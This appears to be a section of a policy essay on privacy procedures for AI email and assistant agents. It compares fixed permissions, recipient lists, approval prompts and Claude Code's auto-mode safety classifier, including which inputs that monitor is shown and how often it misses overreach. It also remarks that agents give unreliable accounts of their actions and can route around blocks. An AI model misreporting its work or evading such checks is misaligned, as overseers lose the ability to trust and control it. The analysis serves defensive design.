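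*The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2015) predicted that technology would remove the need to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a "micro-directive", a simple command for each person's exact situation. An agent that works through the seven steps produces something similar for each message. But such commands are predictable only if the machine issues them consistently, and the models that Thornton and colleagues tested were inconsistent even when given identical requests. Taking a majority vote didn't reliably help.

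A developer can therefore decide common cases in advance, as the tables above do, and leave steps 3 and 4 as standards for unforeseen cases.

### Fixed permissions, recipient lists and constant questions

Fixed permissions are the most predictable alternative. Webber advises companies to decide before deployment which data an agent may see and which outside services it may call. A customer support agent, for example, might get only contact details and recent transactions. Thornton and colleagues built software that enforces a written policy without reading the wording of the request, so clever wording can't widen access. It applied the policy correctly in all 2,520 test cases, which a procedure involving judgement is unlikely to match.

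This works best when the job stays the same, but a personal assistant might rearrange meetings in the morning and compare insurance in the afternoon. Thornton et al.'s software also releases or withholds whole documents, so if the colleague's email includes both a list of free days and the custody hearing, the agent gets both or neither. The agent needs permission to read the calendar to move any meetings, but that permission doesn't control what it then tells the client.

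A list of allowed recipients for each fact, as in *PrivacyFlow*, controls who receives it and would stop actions 3 and 5. However, if the manager is on the list for the clinic visit, the agent may mention the visit to the manager at any time and for any reason. The list also doesn't restrict using the diagnosis to rank policies, because that use has no recipient.

If an agent asks every time, people soon stop reading the questions, so asking is less safe than it seems. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

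Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, it replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would. People may also read a sentence about their health more carefully than a line of code. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that the fiftieth question about an email will get a careful answer.

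Frequent questions also lead people to grant permissions that are far too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule to let some commands run without approval. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules with nearly the same effect. Matt Robb's "always allow" setting had a similar effect.

Users were much more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposed for whole tasks. Some probably just preferred another approach, but they were evidently reading the plans. An email agent could therefore ask once, "I'll offer everyone Monday or Tuesday and give no reason. Is that all right?", and then send the messages.

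### A fixed limit with judgement inside it

Claude Code's automated check combines fixed rules with judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels. Harmless actions such as reading a file go ahead, as do edits inside the user's project, which are easy to undo. A separate AI model judges everything else. Since then, Anthropic has added prohibitions that this model cannot waive, including one on sending code or passwords to outsiders. A user who wants to do that has to turn off the automatic mode or run the command themselves.

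The judging model must decide whether the user authorised an action, "not just an action related to the user's goal". This test is stricter than the related purpose test and probably stricter than implied authority. A request to clean up old branches (separate versions of a program) doesn't authorise the agent to delete them from a shared server, even though deleting them is clearly related to the goal.

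The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or anything the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. An email agent couldn't copy this design completely, because the user's promise to the manager is in the mailbox. A reasonable adaptation would show the judging model the messages the user personally wrote and hide the rest.

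In Anthropic's first tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed, for instance by treating one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. An email agent that finds the user's single message about the diagnosis could easily make the same mistake, which is why the rule for the manager requires a promise.

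An agent can keep working after an action is blocked. Claude Code looks for a safer way to continue, and asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If a check blocked an email that mentioned the clinic, the agent could delete the reason and send only the new time.

The check also saves time by deciding quickly first and reasoning carefully only about the actions it flags. An email agent could do the same by looking for sensitive information or information about other people, and running all seven steps only when it finds some. In Anthropic's tests, careful reasoning cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17%, so a developer might prefer to accept more unnecessary blocks for health information.

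### How the procedure does on the five criteria

The specification had to give an answer for each of the six actions. The procedure does this, although the answer for action 4 depends on the evidence and action 6 needs three separate answers. The procedure also limits questions to the user's own information and to uses that would bring a real benefit.

The agent can apply the procedure with what it knows, because the rule when evidence is missing is to say less. It doesn't need to find out who else reads the manager's mail if its message would mean little to them. But it still has to guess what the colleague would accept, and if the colleague has written to the user only twice, it can base that guess on little except what most people would want.

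Testing is harder because two people who could readily agree on whether the agent found a promise to the manager or left out an unnecessary reason would agree less often about what is "related" or "expected". In their work on ambiguous principles, He and colleagues had five open models judge whether replies complied with 56 principles adapted from Anthropic's. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half the scenarios. One of the five most disputed was a rule to minimise assumptions about the user that the conversation doesn't support. An agent that sees a clinic in a calendar needs a similar rule.

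He et al. also found that models usually read rules broadly unless told otherwise. That is a good reason for step 1 to require a narrow reading explicitly, since a broadly described purpose would weaken every later step.

The specification also had to cover uses of information that don't show up in a message. The log from step 7 helps, but ordinary software should record which files the agent opened, because agents give unreliable accounts of what they have done. The log should link to the calendar entry instead of copying it, so that the log doesn't also disclose the diagnosis. A developer can test for hidden use by running the insurance comparison many times both with and without the clinic appointment in the calendar. If the rankings differ before the user has answered the health question, the agent is using the appointment.

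The authorship rule protects fairly well against manipulation by outsiders. The client can't create permission by claiming to know about the hospital, but can insist that the meeting won't move without a reason, which may lead the agent to ask the user. Repeated insistence could wear the user down, so the agent should treat the user's refusal as final until the user changes it. The procedure offers less protection against the provider. Taking the purpose from the user's request prevents the provider from relying on "to assist you" as the purpose, but the provider still trains the agent, writes the fixed prohibitions and chooses how cautious the check should be. An outside auditor would need access to all of these.

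The procedure is fairer to the colleague than following the user's wishes would be, because the agent leaves the hearing out of the email if it answers "no" on the colleague's behalf. But it answers by estimating what most people would want, without consulting the colleague. The log goes to the user, so if the estimate is wrong and the agent discloses the hearing, the colleague will probably learn of it from another participant.
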